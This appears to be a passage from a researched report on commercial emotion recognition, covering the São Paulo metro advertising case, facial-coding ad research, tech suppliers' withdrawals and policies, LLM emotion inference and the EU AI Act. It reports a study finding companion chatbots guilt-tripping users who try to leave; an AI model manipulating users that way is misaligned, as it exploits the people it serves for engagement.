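A passenger who smiled at a friend's joke while facing the screen would presumably have counted as enjoying the advertisement. In *Data for sale in Brazil* (2020), a summary of its expert opinion for the court, the digital rights group Access Now argued that the doors' inferences about emotions had no scientific basis and could be invasive even if invalid.

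### "Detection, not recognition"

The consumer institute Idec sued ViaQuatro on 30 August 2018. Instituto Alana (2019), a children's rights organisation that joined the case as an adviser to the court, reports that Idec described the doors as automated market research done without the participants' permission. Idec asked the court to have the cameras switched off and to award at least R$100 million in collective damages. The court soon issued an injunction ordering ViaQuatro to stop collecting data within 48 hours or be fined R$50,000 for each day of delay, and later had the company cover the lenses with stickers.

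ViaQuatro replied that its system detected faces but did not recognise them. Recognition identifies a person by comparing their face with stored faces, while detection only establishes that a face is present and classifies it. The company said it deleted each image immediately and kept only statistics, and therefore processed no personal data.

A system that only produces statistics is less dangerous than one that tracks named passengers. But it still has to capture people's faces first, even if it keeps each image for only a fraction of a second. ViaQuatro also had to show that the system deleted the images, and its evidence for this was poor.

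A technical report commissioned by the company relied on a diagram of the data flow, the customer's dashboard, a file of exported results and AdMobilize's promotional video. In the video, the square around a person's face changed colour when the software detected that person again. The report treated this as a sign that the software had not remembered them. Teofilo and colleagues, whose opinion criticised ViaQuatro, pointed out that a program can change the colour of a square and still store the face. They said that nobody had examined the traffic between the cameras and AdMobilize or the data on AdMobilize's servers, but did not claim that the report's conclusion was false.

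People rarely find out about such screens. In 2017 an advertising display outside a pizzeria in Oslo crashed, and a passer-by saw text that seemed to describe him, including his sex, approximate age, glasses and attention to the screen. The restaurant said it had only been running a trial, and it removed the sensor. In São Paulo, the prosecutors complained that the camera's position in the panel hid it from people looking at the advertisement.

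### The judgments of 2021 and 2023

Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição ruled against ViaQuatro on 7 May 2021, in a trial judgment issued under the letterhead of the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021). She placed the burden of proof on ViaQuatro, which had never asked for an expert to examine the doors. The company offered an expert report from a separate lawsuit that three individuals had brought against it and lost. She refused to admit the report because Idec and the other parties had been unable to question the expert. She also noted that the expert had tested identical equipment, not the doors themselves.

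The judge ruled that ViaQuatro had violated passengers' rights as consumers and their right to control the use of their image. The company had admitted detecting passengers' faces and inferring their sex, age group and emotions, and passengers had neither known nor agreed. Her ruling did not depend on whether the doors could identify anyone. She distinguished the doors from security cameras, which protect passengers, and gave weight to the fact that children were among those filmed.

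Conceição also wrote that merely detecting a face "seems to already touch the concept of biometric data", which Brazil's data protection law treats as sensitive. She relied on a 2019 decree that lists face shape among the features that organisations might collect for automated recognition. This reasoning is more open to challenge, because ViaQuatro denied using the features for recognition, and the data protection law covers biometric data only when they are linked to a person. That law also took effect after the injunction had stopped the cameras, so she applied it to any future use. The consumer law arguments are stronger, and they would apply even if the images were anonymous.

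The decision allows ViaQuatro to switch the cameras back on if it first informs passengers clearly and obtains their consent, although Access Now welcomed it as a ban on facial recognition in the metro. Obtaining consent is hard on a crowded platform because the cameras have to film people before the company can know whether they have agreed. ViaQuatro could ask volunteers to stand in a marked area, but it would then lose the large, general audience that made the doors attractive.

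Conceição awarded R$100,000 (about $19,000 at the time), a thousandth of what Idec had asked for. She called Idec's demand extremely excessive, partly because nobody had proved that ViaQuatro had shared, published or permanently stored the images, and partly because paying that much might have affected the metro's service or fares. The money was to go to a public fund, not to individual passengers.

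Both sides appealed, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022). On 10 May 2023 the appeal court upheld the finding and raised the damages to R$500,000 (Idec, 2023). ViaQuatro could still appeal. Access Now had estimated that the doors affected about 350,000 people, so the damages were roughly R$1.43 per person, less than the price of a metro ticket. That amount is unlikely to deter a large advertiser, although the ban on filming without consent might. Brasil de Fato's *Como suas fotos são armazenadas?* (2026) reported that Idec was campaigning in June 2026 for rules on facial biometrics in general.

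### Testing advertisements on volunteers

Most advertising research on faces, unlike the São Paulo metro doors, uses people who have agreed to take part. Realeyes, founded in 2007, and Affectiva, which Rosalind Picard and Rana el Kaliouby founded in 2009, built businesses on testing commercials by webcam. The Swedish company Smart Eye bought Affectiva in 2021. Members of a paid panel who accept an invitation from a research company watch the commercial at home with their cameras on. They know that software is analysing their faces, and they can close the browser to stop.

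The software scores every frame for movements such as a smile or a lowered brow. It may subtract each viewer's resting score, since some people's faces look gloomy when relaxed. It then averages the scores across viewers to plot each expression second by second. An advertiser can see, for example, that viewers smiled at a dog but not at the slogan, and edit the ad accordingly.

To turn a curve into a prediction, analysts first reduce it to a few features, such as its average, its highest point and whether it rises towards the end. They then fit a model to earlier commercials with known results. A simple version is

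P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × average + c × peak)))

where a, b and c are numbers estimated from those earlier commercials. Suppose, for illustration, that a is −2, b is 0.05 and c is 0.04. A commercial with an average smile score of 13.5 and a peak of 35 has a 52% chance of success. One with the same average but a peak of only 20 has a 37% chance. "Success" means whatever the analysts recorded for the earlier commercials, which may be viewers' opinions, their stated plans to buy or actual sales.

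### What smiles predict

Researchers from Affectiva and their academic colleagues published much of the early evidence. In *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent* (2015), Daniel McDuff, el Kaliouby, Jeffrey Cohn and Picard used facial responses to predict what viewers said about commercials. Thales Teixeira, Picard and el Kaliouby studied amusement and the intention to buy in *Why, When, and How Much to Entertain Consumers in Advertisements?* (2014). McDuff and Jonah Berger studied sharing in *Why Do Some Advertisements Get Shared More than Others?* (2020). Two university researchers, Tim Höfling and Georg Alpers, published *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects* (2023). Realeyes tested sales with the food company Mars.

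| Study | Sample | Outcome | Result | Vendor involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | 1,223 viewers, 170 commercials | Liking; change in intention to buy | AUC of 0.85; AUC of 0.78 | Affectiva |
| Teixeira and colleagues | 178 viewers, 82 commercials | Intention to buy | Rose with amusement, then fell | Affectiva |
| McDuff and Berger | Over 2,000 viewers, 230 commercials | Willingness to share | Higher with positive expressions and disgust, lower with sadness | Affectiva |
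| Höfling and Alpers | 219 viewers | Opinion of the commercial and brand | Faces improved on self-reported emotion alone | None |
| Realeyes and Mars | Over 22,000 viewers, 149 commercials | Sales | 75% accuracy | Realeyes |

AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks examples. A value of 0.85 means that, given a random liked commercial and a random disliked one, the model scores the liked one higher 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a good result, in line with Cowen and colleagues' success with averaged expressions.

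However, predicting liking is useful only if it is cheaper or better than asking. Viewers on a paid panel can simply say whether they enjoyed the film. Höfling and Alpers provide some support for the software, since facial movements improved their predictions even after they accounted for the emotions viewers reported. Second-by-second curves also show which scene worked, which people may not remember accurately.

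Intention to buy is harder to interpret. McDuff and colleagues found that making people smile was not enough, and that a burst of smiling worked better when the brand had appeared just before it. Teixeira and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, more entertaining commercials were less persuasive, which is a reason not to maximise smiles. Both studies relied on what viewers said they would buy, and people often don't follow through.

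Only the Realeyes test in the table checked its predictions against sales. Its accuracy implies about 112 correct predictions for 149 commercials. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 82%, assuming that the model was tested on commercials it had not been trained on. How much the accuracy shows also depends on how many of the commercials raised sales. If two thirds did, a program that always predicted success would have been right 67% of the time. Realeyes had an interest in the outcome, and an independent team would need to repeat the test with other companies' products before a buyer could rely on it.

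Independent research on advertising and sales has mostly not examined facial expressions. In *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (2015), Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues tested how well six methods, including questionnaires, eye tracking and heart rate but not facial coding, predicted the sales response to television commercials. Brain scans added the most to what the questionnaires already predicted.

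Sales are also hard to predict because most commercials change them so little. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021) studied television advertising for 288 consumer brands and found generally small effects, many statistically indistinguishable from zero. Facial coding can help an advertiser choose between two edits of a commercial, but there is little public evidence that the chosen edit sells much more.

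### Facebook's document on teenagers' moods

Advertisers can also infer how people feel without a camera. On 1 May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a confidential 23-page document that Facebook executives in Australia had prepared for one of the country's largest banks. According to the newspaper, the company said it could analyse posts, photographs and other activity to tell when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or "useless". The document covered 6.4 million high school pupils, students and young workers, some only 14. It described how their moods changed over the week and referred to moments when they needed "a confidence boost".

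Facebook first apologised and promised to investigate. It then called the article misleading and said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. The company said an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people expressed themselves, using anonymous and aggregated data that was "never used to target ads". It admitted that the work had bypassed its research review process.

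The document is good evidence that Facebook's staff thought an advertiser would value information about teenagers' low moods. It doesn't show that anyone bought advertisements aimed at unhappy teenagers, or that the inferences were accurate, since a 15-year-old who writes "I'm such a failure" may be joking.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, made a stronger allegation in April 2025, when she told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had let advertisers target teenagers when they felt down, for example by showing a beauty advertisement to a girl who had just deleted a selfie. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected her testimony as false. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records from the advertising system.

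Other companies now openly promote emotional inference. In April 2025 LG's advertising business announced that it would use Zenapse's "large emotion model" on its televisions, Ars Technica reported. LG's sets already identify what a household watches. Zenapse's software combines this with other data to sort viewers into groups such as "goal-driven achievers" and "emotionally engaged planners", and advertisers can choose messages to suit each group. The model seems to infer lasting attitudes more than passing moods, despite its name. Several people may also share a television, so a household's emotional profile may not describe any one of them.

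### When persuasion becomes manipulation

All advertising tries to influence people, and much of it appeals to their feelings. A charity that shows a hungry child wants viewers to feel pity, but few people would call this manipulation if the child exists and the money helps. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more narrowly, as covert influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. In their account, the person still makes a choice but doesn't understand how someone else has steered it.

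Emotion recognition could make this easier in three ways. It could time an offer to a moment of weakness, such as by showing a loan advertisement when a gambler sounds desperate. It could also hide the reason for the offer, so that the gambler thinks it is a coincidence and has no reason to be wary. And people may be unable to refuse the analysis, because the camera is on their metro platform or the system is built into a service they need.

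By these criteria, the São Paulo doors were closer to what Idec's lawyer called "a kind of forced market research" than to manipulation. ViaQuatro concealed the analysis and gave passengers no way to refuse it, but there is no evidence that the screens chose an advertisement to suit one passenger's mood. The system Wynn-Williams described would meet all three criteria. A webcam panel meets none of them, at least for the volunteers.

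Some philosophers object that manipulation can be open. A relative who says "go then, leave me here alone" is manipulating a visitor who knows what is happening. If so, disclosure will not always solve the problem. A notice saying "we choose offers based on your mood" would help people calm enough to read it, but the offers are meant for people who are not. An effective safeguard would have to limit when offers are made, for example by forbidding lenders to use any signal of distress.

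### How well emotional targeting works

People who fear manipulation assume that mood affects spending and that a company can exploit this. In *Misery Is Not Miserly* (2008), Cynthia Cryder and colleagues showed volunteers either a sad or a neutral film clip and then offered to sell them a water bottle. The sad group was willing to pay $2.11 on average, and the neutral group $0.56. The difference is large, but only 33 people took part, and small experiments often overstate effects.

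Large online experiments have found much smaller effects on mood. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues (2014) altered the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. When the researchers removed some positive posts, users wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. The effect was 0.02 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small. The experiment tested whether a platform could change moods, not whether it could exploit them, but it suggests that a platform cannot easily make people sad to sell them something.

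The best-known field test of psychological targeting concerned personality. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) ran Facebook campaigns that reached 3.5 million people, and reported up to 50% more purchases when the advertisement matched the audience's inferred personality. The 50% figure came from a campaign for a beauty retailer, in which about 3.1 million people saw the advertisements and 390, or one in 8,000, bought something. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software had chosen which users saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

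Companion chatbots provide the clearest recent evidence that timing matters. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular apps. In 37% of them, the chatbot responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app. The chatbots didn't need to interpret facial expressions to time these replies, because a goodbye is easy to detect.

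Inaccurate mood detection would not protect people from such tactics. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users feel desperate, and a program flags 30 of them along with 95 others. Of the flagged users, 24% are desperate, nearly five times the rate among all users. That would be far too inaccurate for a medical diagnosis, but an advertiser loses almost nothing by showing a loan offer to the 95 who don't want it, and most of the harm falls on the 30 who are desperate.

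### Is better-tested advertising harmless?

Advertisers have a reasonable defence of much of this work. People will see advertisements anyway, and most would prefer ones that are funny or relevant. Nobody loses a job or gets searched because a commercial scored badly. ViaQuatro's passengers saw the same screens whether or not the camera was on, and the company said it kept only totals. Advertising can also pay for things people want, including public transport.

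The defence largely succeeds for volunteers on a webcam panel. They agreed to the analysis and are paid for it, and errors about individuals mostly cancel out in the average. If the software is useless, the advertiser bears the cost. People who later see the commercial might object if it were misleading or exploited a weakness, but they would have the same objection if the advertiser had tested it with a questionnaire.

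The defence is weaker for the platform doors. The São Paulo prosecutors argued that the research did nothing to improve the metro and that ViaQuatro kept all the profit instead of using it to keep fares down. Passengers who had paid for a journey were also supplying market research for free. Even if none of them bought anything they regretted, the company had made a decision that was theirs to make.

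ViaQuatro could have tested its advertisements honestly and cheaply by inviting 300 passengers to watch the screen in return for a free ticket. If 30% of them had smiled at an advertisement, the standard error would have been about 2.6 percentage points, which is precise enough for most decisions about an advertising campaign. The company could also have asked them what made them smile.

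## Microsoft's withdrawal in 2022 and the arrival of general-purpose models

ViaQuatro got its emotion software from AdMobilize, and Network Rail sent images of passengers' faces to Amazon. Organisations like these rarely build such software themselves, so a large supplier that stops selling it can affect many customers at once. On 21 June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion recognition from Azure Face, a cloud service that analysed faces in photographs sent by other companies' programs.

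### What Microsoft removed and what it kept

Azure Face had returned scores for seven emotions and "neutral". Microsoft retired these scores along with the service's estimates of gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers could no longer get access, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Anyone could still use the service to find a face in a picture or check the face for blur, glasses and head angle. Microsoft kept selling facial recognition, which identifies people, but customers now had to apply and explain what they wanted it for.

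Microsoft (2022) gave three reasons for dropping emotion recognition: scientists did not agree on what "emotions" are, inferences from faces might not hold across uses, regions and demographic groups, and such analysis heightened privacy concerns. In a separate post about Azure, Microsoft added that customers could misuse the results to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

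This was a striking change for a company whose website had once called such expressions universal. Microsoft's reasons are not equally strong. A system could predict quite well what people say they feel even if psychologists disagreed about the definition of emotion. The doubt about whether the system generalises is more serious, because a customer in Lagos or Seoul needs to know that the scores mean the same thing there. The worry about misuse would apply even to a system that worked perfectly. Neither announcement included an error rate, so outsiders could not tell how well the product had performed in Microsoft's own tests.

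Annette Zimmermann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, offered a more practical explanation in VentureBeat's *Microsoft's new moves in responsible AI*. She believed Microsoft was giving up the feature because it might have no control over how customers used it. That fits the company's own point about misuse. A cloud supplier that returns emotion scores for a photograph may never learn whether the customer uses them to sort photos or to assess employees.

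The withdrawal was also narrower than many people assumed. Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, a response from a group of researchers, pointed out that the withdrawal covered only "open-ended" access to Azure Face. For its other systems that claimed to infer emotions, Microsoft promised careful analysis, a much weaker commitment.

Microsoft kept using the retired features in its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. The scientific objections apply to this app too. But a blind user who hears that a friend looks sad can ask the friend, and nobody loses a job if the app is wrong. Microsoft also controls what the app does with the result, which it could not do with an outside customer's product.

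Microsoft's rules for customers later became broader than the original withdrawal. A July 2025 version of its *AI code of conduct* forbids attempts to infer emotional states from people's "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics", with facial expressions and speech patterns among its examples. The code does not count the position of the mouth, such as a smile or a frown, as a sensitive attribute. A customer may therefore record that an applicant smiled but not conclude that the applicant was happy. This distinction is scientifically sensible, but it would not stop an employer from scoring applicants on whether they smile. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* repeats the ban on inferring emotions from faces and separately bars use by or for American police departments.

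### What Amazon and Google still offer

In August 2019, three years before Microsoft retired its emotion feature, Amazon said that its Rekognition service had become more accurate at detecting seven emotions and could now detect an eighth, fear (The Next Web, *Amazon says its facial recognition tech can now detect fear*, 2019).

In 2026 Rekognition still returned all eight labels, or "unknown", each with a confidence level from 0 to 100. Amazon Web Services' *Emotion*, a reference page for developers, repeats the company's warning that the label does not establish what a person feels, and notes that someone who looks sad may be pretending. The company also forbids customers to use the feature in a way that violates the EU's AI Act or any other applicable law.

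The warning is correct, but most buyers who follow it will have little use for the software. A picture editor can search an archive for sad-looking faces, but an employer or a railway company usually wants to know about the person rather than the expression. The legal condition lets Amazon cut off a customer that breaks the law, but it adds no restriction on uses that are already legal.

Google (2015) introduced its Cloud Vision service as able to detect "faces with associated emotions" and suggested using it for marketing. Five years later, a panel of senior Google executives and engineers held back new services for reading emotion, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. The existing service stayed on sale, and in 2021 another internal committee began reviewing it, according to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a republished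 Reuters report.

Whatever the review concluded, the feature remained available. Google Cloud's *Detect faces*, in a version from August 2026, still describes "emotional state" as an attribute of a face. The service rates joy, sorrow, anger and surprise on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The page has no warning like Amazon's, although it does say that the service cannot recognise specific individuals. Microsoft, by contrast, lets approved customers identify individuals but does not offer emotion ratings.

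| Supplier | Earlier product | Latest documented position |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Seven emotions and "neutral" | Retired for customers by June 2023, and customers may not infer emotions from faces, movements or speech |
| Amazon | Seven emotions, with fear added in 2019 | Still available, with a warning that the label is not the person's inner state |
| Google | Emotions in faces since 2015 | Still available for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise |

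In September 2021, Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that company ethics committees could in theory work better than any other solution if they became transparent and independent, but he did not think this was realistic. Google's case supports his view. Its two committees had similar concerns about the same kind of product, and there is no public explanation of why one committee blocked new versions while the old version stayed on sale.

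### How a general model infers a feeling

By the time Microsoft's deadline passed in 2023, the need for dedicated emotion products was starting to shrink. A developer can now send a photograph or recording to a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and ask how the person in it feels.

The model first converts everything it receives into lists of numbers. It cuts the picture into small patches and makes one list for each, and does the same for short slices of sound and for pieces of words. (Some voice products transcribe speech first, which discards the tone.) A large network then combines these lists, so that the word "funeral" in the question can change how the patches around the mouth affect the answer. Finally, the model writes its answer one piece of text at a time. The probability of an answer made of pieces w(1) to w(n) is

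P(answer | input) = P(w(1) | input) × P(w(2) | input, w(1)) × … × P(w(n) | input, w(1), …, w(n−1))

A general model computes each of these probabilities with the same softmax step that older classifiers use, but it divides the probability among tens of thousands of pieces of text. A classifier like the one Barsoum and colleagues built divides it among eight emotions, so it cannot output "tired", "concentrating" or "I can't tell from this picture", as a general model can.

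A customer can restrict a general-purpose model to a fixed list of emotions. Suppose a model asked to describe a face in one word would give "tired" a probability of 45%, "frustrated" 25%, "angry" 12% and "sad" 10%, with the rest spread over other words. An employer's program instead instructs it to choose only between "angry" and "sad". If the relative odds stay the same, the probability of "angry" rises to 12 / (12 + 10), or about 55%. The manager's dashboard then shows the employee as angry, although the model's most likely answer without the restriction was "tired".

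General-purpose models also learn about emotion from large amounts of text and captioned pictures, including novels, news reports and conversations, so developers don't need a sentiment corpus to train them. In some of this text people describe their own feelings, which is an advantage over a collection of faces labelled by strangers. But people who write about their feelings rarely attach a photograph of their face at that moment, so what the models learn about faces still comes largely from observers' descriptions.

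General-purpose models are also harder to audit than fixed classifiers. A fixed classifier normally gives the same scores for the same picture, so a tester can measure its false positive rate once and expect it to hold for similar pictures. A general-purpose model's answer can change with the wording of the question, the rest of the conversation or an update by the developer. The model often adds a fluent explanation, such as "the tight jaw suggests frustration", but this is also generated text and does not prove that the jaw affected the answer.

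In older conversational systems, as Ifländer and colleagues explain, one component inferred the user's emotion and another produced the reply. In a language model, the user's apparent state shapes the reply directly, so there may be no emotion label. A customer who types in capital letters may get a more soothing answer without the software recording the word "angry". An auditor can test whether the replies differ, but has no list of inferred emotions to inspect.

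### What the newer tests measure

In *Evaluating the performance of general purpose large language models in identifying human facial emotions*, Benjamin Nelson and colleagues (2025) tested three models on NimStim, a standard set of photographs of actors posing expressions. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the intended expression in 86% of the photographs (kappa 0.83), Google's Gemini 2.0 in 84% (0.81) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 74% (0.70). GPT-4o and Gemini matched or beat human raters overall, but all three models often got fear wrong.

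That is impressive for software not built for the task. However, the test counted an answer as correct if it matched the expression that the photographers had requested, so it does not measure whether the models can tell what the actors felt. Psychologists have used NimStim for many years, so the models' training data may also have included its pictures.

Language models do even better, compared with people, when the situation is described in words. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests, which ask, for example, what someone in a short story probably feels, or what a colleague should do about it. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. The characters are fictional and cannot report their feelings,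 so the scores again measure agreement with other people's judgement, in this case the test designers' answer key.

Video was harder, at least in 2025. *EmoBench-M* (He Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined pictures, sound and speech in 13 kinds of task, and the models it tested did significantly worse than people. The uneven results for Qwen2.5-Omni on Western and other material also come from comparing its answers with labels. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies with stronger ones, which probably score higher. But as Ifländer and colleagues point out, the benchmarks still use the old emotion categories even though the models can now work without them.

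Comparisons with self-report are much rarer. In *Can Third Parties Read Our Emotions?*, Jiayi Li and colleagues (2025) asked writers to label the emotions in their own texts, then had other people and several language models label the same texts. Both the human annotators and the models had significant limitations, but the models came closer to the writers' labels in almost every comparison.

If a model identifies a writer's feelings more accurately than annotators do, some of its apparent errors on benchmarks scored against human ratings are actually the annotators' mistakes. The result also weakens the argument that software can only copy what observers see. But the study used writing, where people can say outright how they feel, so it doesn't show that a model can do as well with a silent face.

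None of these tests measured accuracy in the sense of predicting a later outcome, such as who will resign.

### Whether context helps

Supporters of general models have reason to hope that context will solve some of the old problems. A general model can use the whole picture, the conversation and a description of the day's events, unlike a classifier that is given only a cropped face.

However, context also influences raters. Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and 60 of the 100 passengers at the gate say they are angry. Raters who know about the cancellation label 90 of them angry. A model given the same information labels all 100 angry. It matches the raters' labels for 90 passengers and the passengers' own reports for 60, without using anything in their faces.

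A developer who tested the model only against the raters' judgements would conclude that it was excellent at recognising anger. The developer could measure what the faces contribute by repeating the test with only the description. If the score barely changes, the model is estimating how people usually feel about cancelled flights. That estimate may be enough for an airline deciding how many staff to send to the gate, but it doesn't identify which passengers are angry.

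The limited evidence on self-report suggests that context helps somewhat. When Li and colleagues gave the language models demographic information about the writers, agreement with the writers' own labels improved by a small but statistically significant amount. Information about people's tasks also helped in Kaur and colleagues' workplace study. Neither study tested a recent model that could use a face, a voice and the history of a conversation together. Until somebody runs such a test with enough people reporting their own feelings, higher scores from context mainly indicate better agreement with raters.

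To interpret an employee's face better, a model might need context such as the employee's calendar, recent messages and medical history. An employer that supplied all of these would gain some accuracy but collect more of what the employee may want to keep private, and the scores don't measure that loss of privacy.

### What the developers' policies forbid

The main model developers restrict emotion inference through their terms of use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "inference regarding an individual's emotions in the workplace and educational settings", except where necessary for medical or safety reasons. The wording closely follows European law, and OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists the same practice among those the Act forbids. But OpenAI's policy applies to customers everywhere and isn't limited to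 faces, voices and other biometric data. It therefore covers an employer's analysis of staff messages, which the European Commission considers outside the EU's ban.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is broader, forbidding customers to build or support systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in any setting, again with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. The policy also says that its surveillance rules do not prohibit analysis that people have agreed to, such as in a consumer app. Read literally, this exception might apply to employees who signed a consent form.

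The table applies the two policies to five invented cases. It is a literal reading, and the companies may interpret their own rules differently.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An employer scores staff messages for anger | Prohibited, unless staff have agreed | Prohibited |
| A school scores pupils for boredom | Prohibited, unless they have agreed | Prohibited |
| An advertiser analyses the faces of paid volunteers | Allowed, since they have agreed | Outside the rule on emotions, but a rule on classifying people by biometric data may apply |
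| Police analyse a suspect's recorded interview | Prohibited, unless a government contract allows it | Requires OpenAI's approval |
| A crisis line checks messages for despair | Allowed for medical or safety reasons | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |

The differences are greatest in policing. Anthropic bans the use of its models to make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge or arrest someone, but it can agree to different terms with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires law enforcement agencies to get its review and approval, and can grant other partners exceptions case by case. Both companies can therefore negotiate terms that differ from their public policies, and outsiders may never see those negotiations.

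Google relies on more general rules. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids monitoring people without their consent, and making automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment "without human supervision". An employer could try to satisfy these rules while still scoring staff for anger, by getting them to sign a consent form and having a manager look at the scores and approve each decision.

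### What is known about enforcement

All three companies say they look for violations. Anthropic has a team that monitors use and may warn customers, slow down or limit their access, or close their accounts. OpenAI also says customers may lose access, and it lets them appeal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, describes using automated systems and human review. There appear to be no public figures on how many customers any of them has stopped for inferring emotions, so outsiders can't judge whether the bans work.

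The best evidence that such policies have any effect is a report, cited in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, that American law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's policy. At the time, the policy banned tracking a person's location, communications or "emotional state" without consent. The agencies were objecting to the limits on surveillance in general, and it is unclear whether any had wanted to analyse emotions. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* described the 2025 revision of its law enforcement rules as a clarification that did not change what was allowed.

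Violations are hard to detect because an innocent request can look exactly like a forbidden one. "Describe this person's mood" might come from an app for blind people, a novelist with an old photograph or a company that scores job interviews. The developer sees the picture and the question, but usually not how the answer is used. A customer can also avoid the word "emotion" and ask the model to rate "enthusiasm" or "customer warmth" among ten other qualities. Developers could ask large business customers to describe their uses in advance and audit some of them, as Microsoft does for facial recognition, though this would catch careless companies more easily than dishonest ones.

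### What one company's withdrawal can achieve

Microsoft's decision removed a major supplier. Businesses that had built products on Azure Face had to drop the emotion feature, find another source or develop their own, and some probably decided that replacing it wasn't worth the trouble. An employee or regulator who doubts a vendor's claims can also point out that one of the world's largest software companies sold the same kind of product, gave it up and published its reasons.

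But customers could easily switch to another supplier. Network Rail documents from April 2023, ten months after Microsoft's announcement, describe software from Amazon. Microsoft's decision also did not establish a norm strong enough to make Amazon or Google follow. The later policies for general-purpose models look more like a norm, but OpenAI's wording suggests that this norm owes more to European legislation than to Microsoft's example. Microsoft itself remained interested in emotion recognition, as its patent filing on expressions in meetings shows.

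General-purpose models further weaken the effect of Microsoft's withdrawal. Microsoft now sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, the same cloud that hosted the retired feature. A customer may be able to use one of these models to get roughly what Azure Face used to provide, and the main obstacle is a contract clause. Companies can download other models and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot see the requests or close an account.

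Microsoft could remove the emotion scores from Azure Face without damaging the rest of the service. Developers cannot easily remove emotion recognition from a general-purpose model, because the same ability helps the model translate a love letter, summarise a novel or respond properly to someone in despair. They can train the model to decline questions about a stranger's face, although this will sometimes frustrate blind users. Even this restriction is hardly possible for written messages, because a model that could not recognise an angry email would be poor at helping someone reply to it.

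## The European Union's partial ban

OpenAI's rule against inferring people's emotions at work and in education closely follows the European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act forbids particular emotion recognition practices but leaves the technology itself legal, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, so an advertiser may be free to use software that an employer is not allowed to use.

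### Three sets of rules

Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data, such as their faces or voices. The Act bans using AI to infer emotions at work and in education, with two exceptions, and sets requirements for the uses it permits.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires | Applies from |
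|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, Article 5(1)(f) | Work and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform, Article 50(3) | Permitted uses, apart from some work against crime | The deployer tells people that the system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III | Permitted uses | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

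The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must inform people by the time they are first exposed to it. A railway company that analysed passengers' faces would have to put up its sign where passengers would see it before reaching the camera. This rule would not require their consent, although the GDPR might.

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market. Providers will have to assess the risks, examine their training data for bias and tell deployers how accurate the system is. The Act does not specify what counts as a correct answer, so a provider could apparently comply by reporting only how often its software's output matches annotators' labels.

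Recital 44, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives the reasons for the ban. It cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies. The key shortcomings it lists are limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. A 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues had graded the evidence on the same three criteria, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cite it in a footnote. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, says more bluntly in its one-page guide *Forbudt brug af AI* that AI cannot reliably infer people's feelings from data.

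The recital's other argument is that employers and schools have the power to make decisions that greatly affect workers and pupils, who are poorly placed to refuse the analysis or challenge its results. This argument would apply even if the software were accurate.

### What counts as inferring an emotion

The Commission issued its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. For now, they are the most detailed account of what the ban covers, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

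The Commission reads Article 5(1)(f) as applying only when four conditions are met: someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system; the system infers emotions; it does so in the area of work or education; and there is no medical or safety reason for it.

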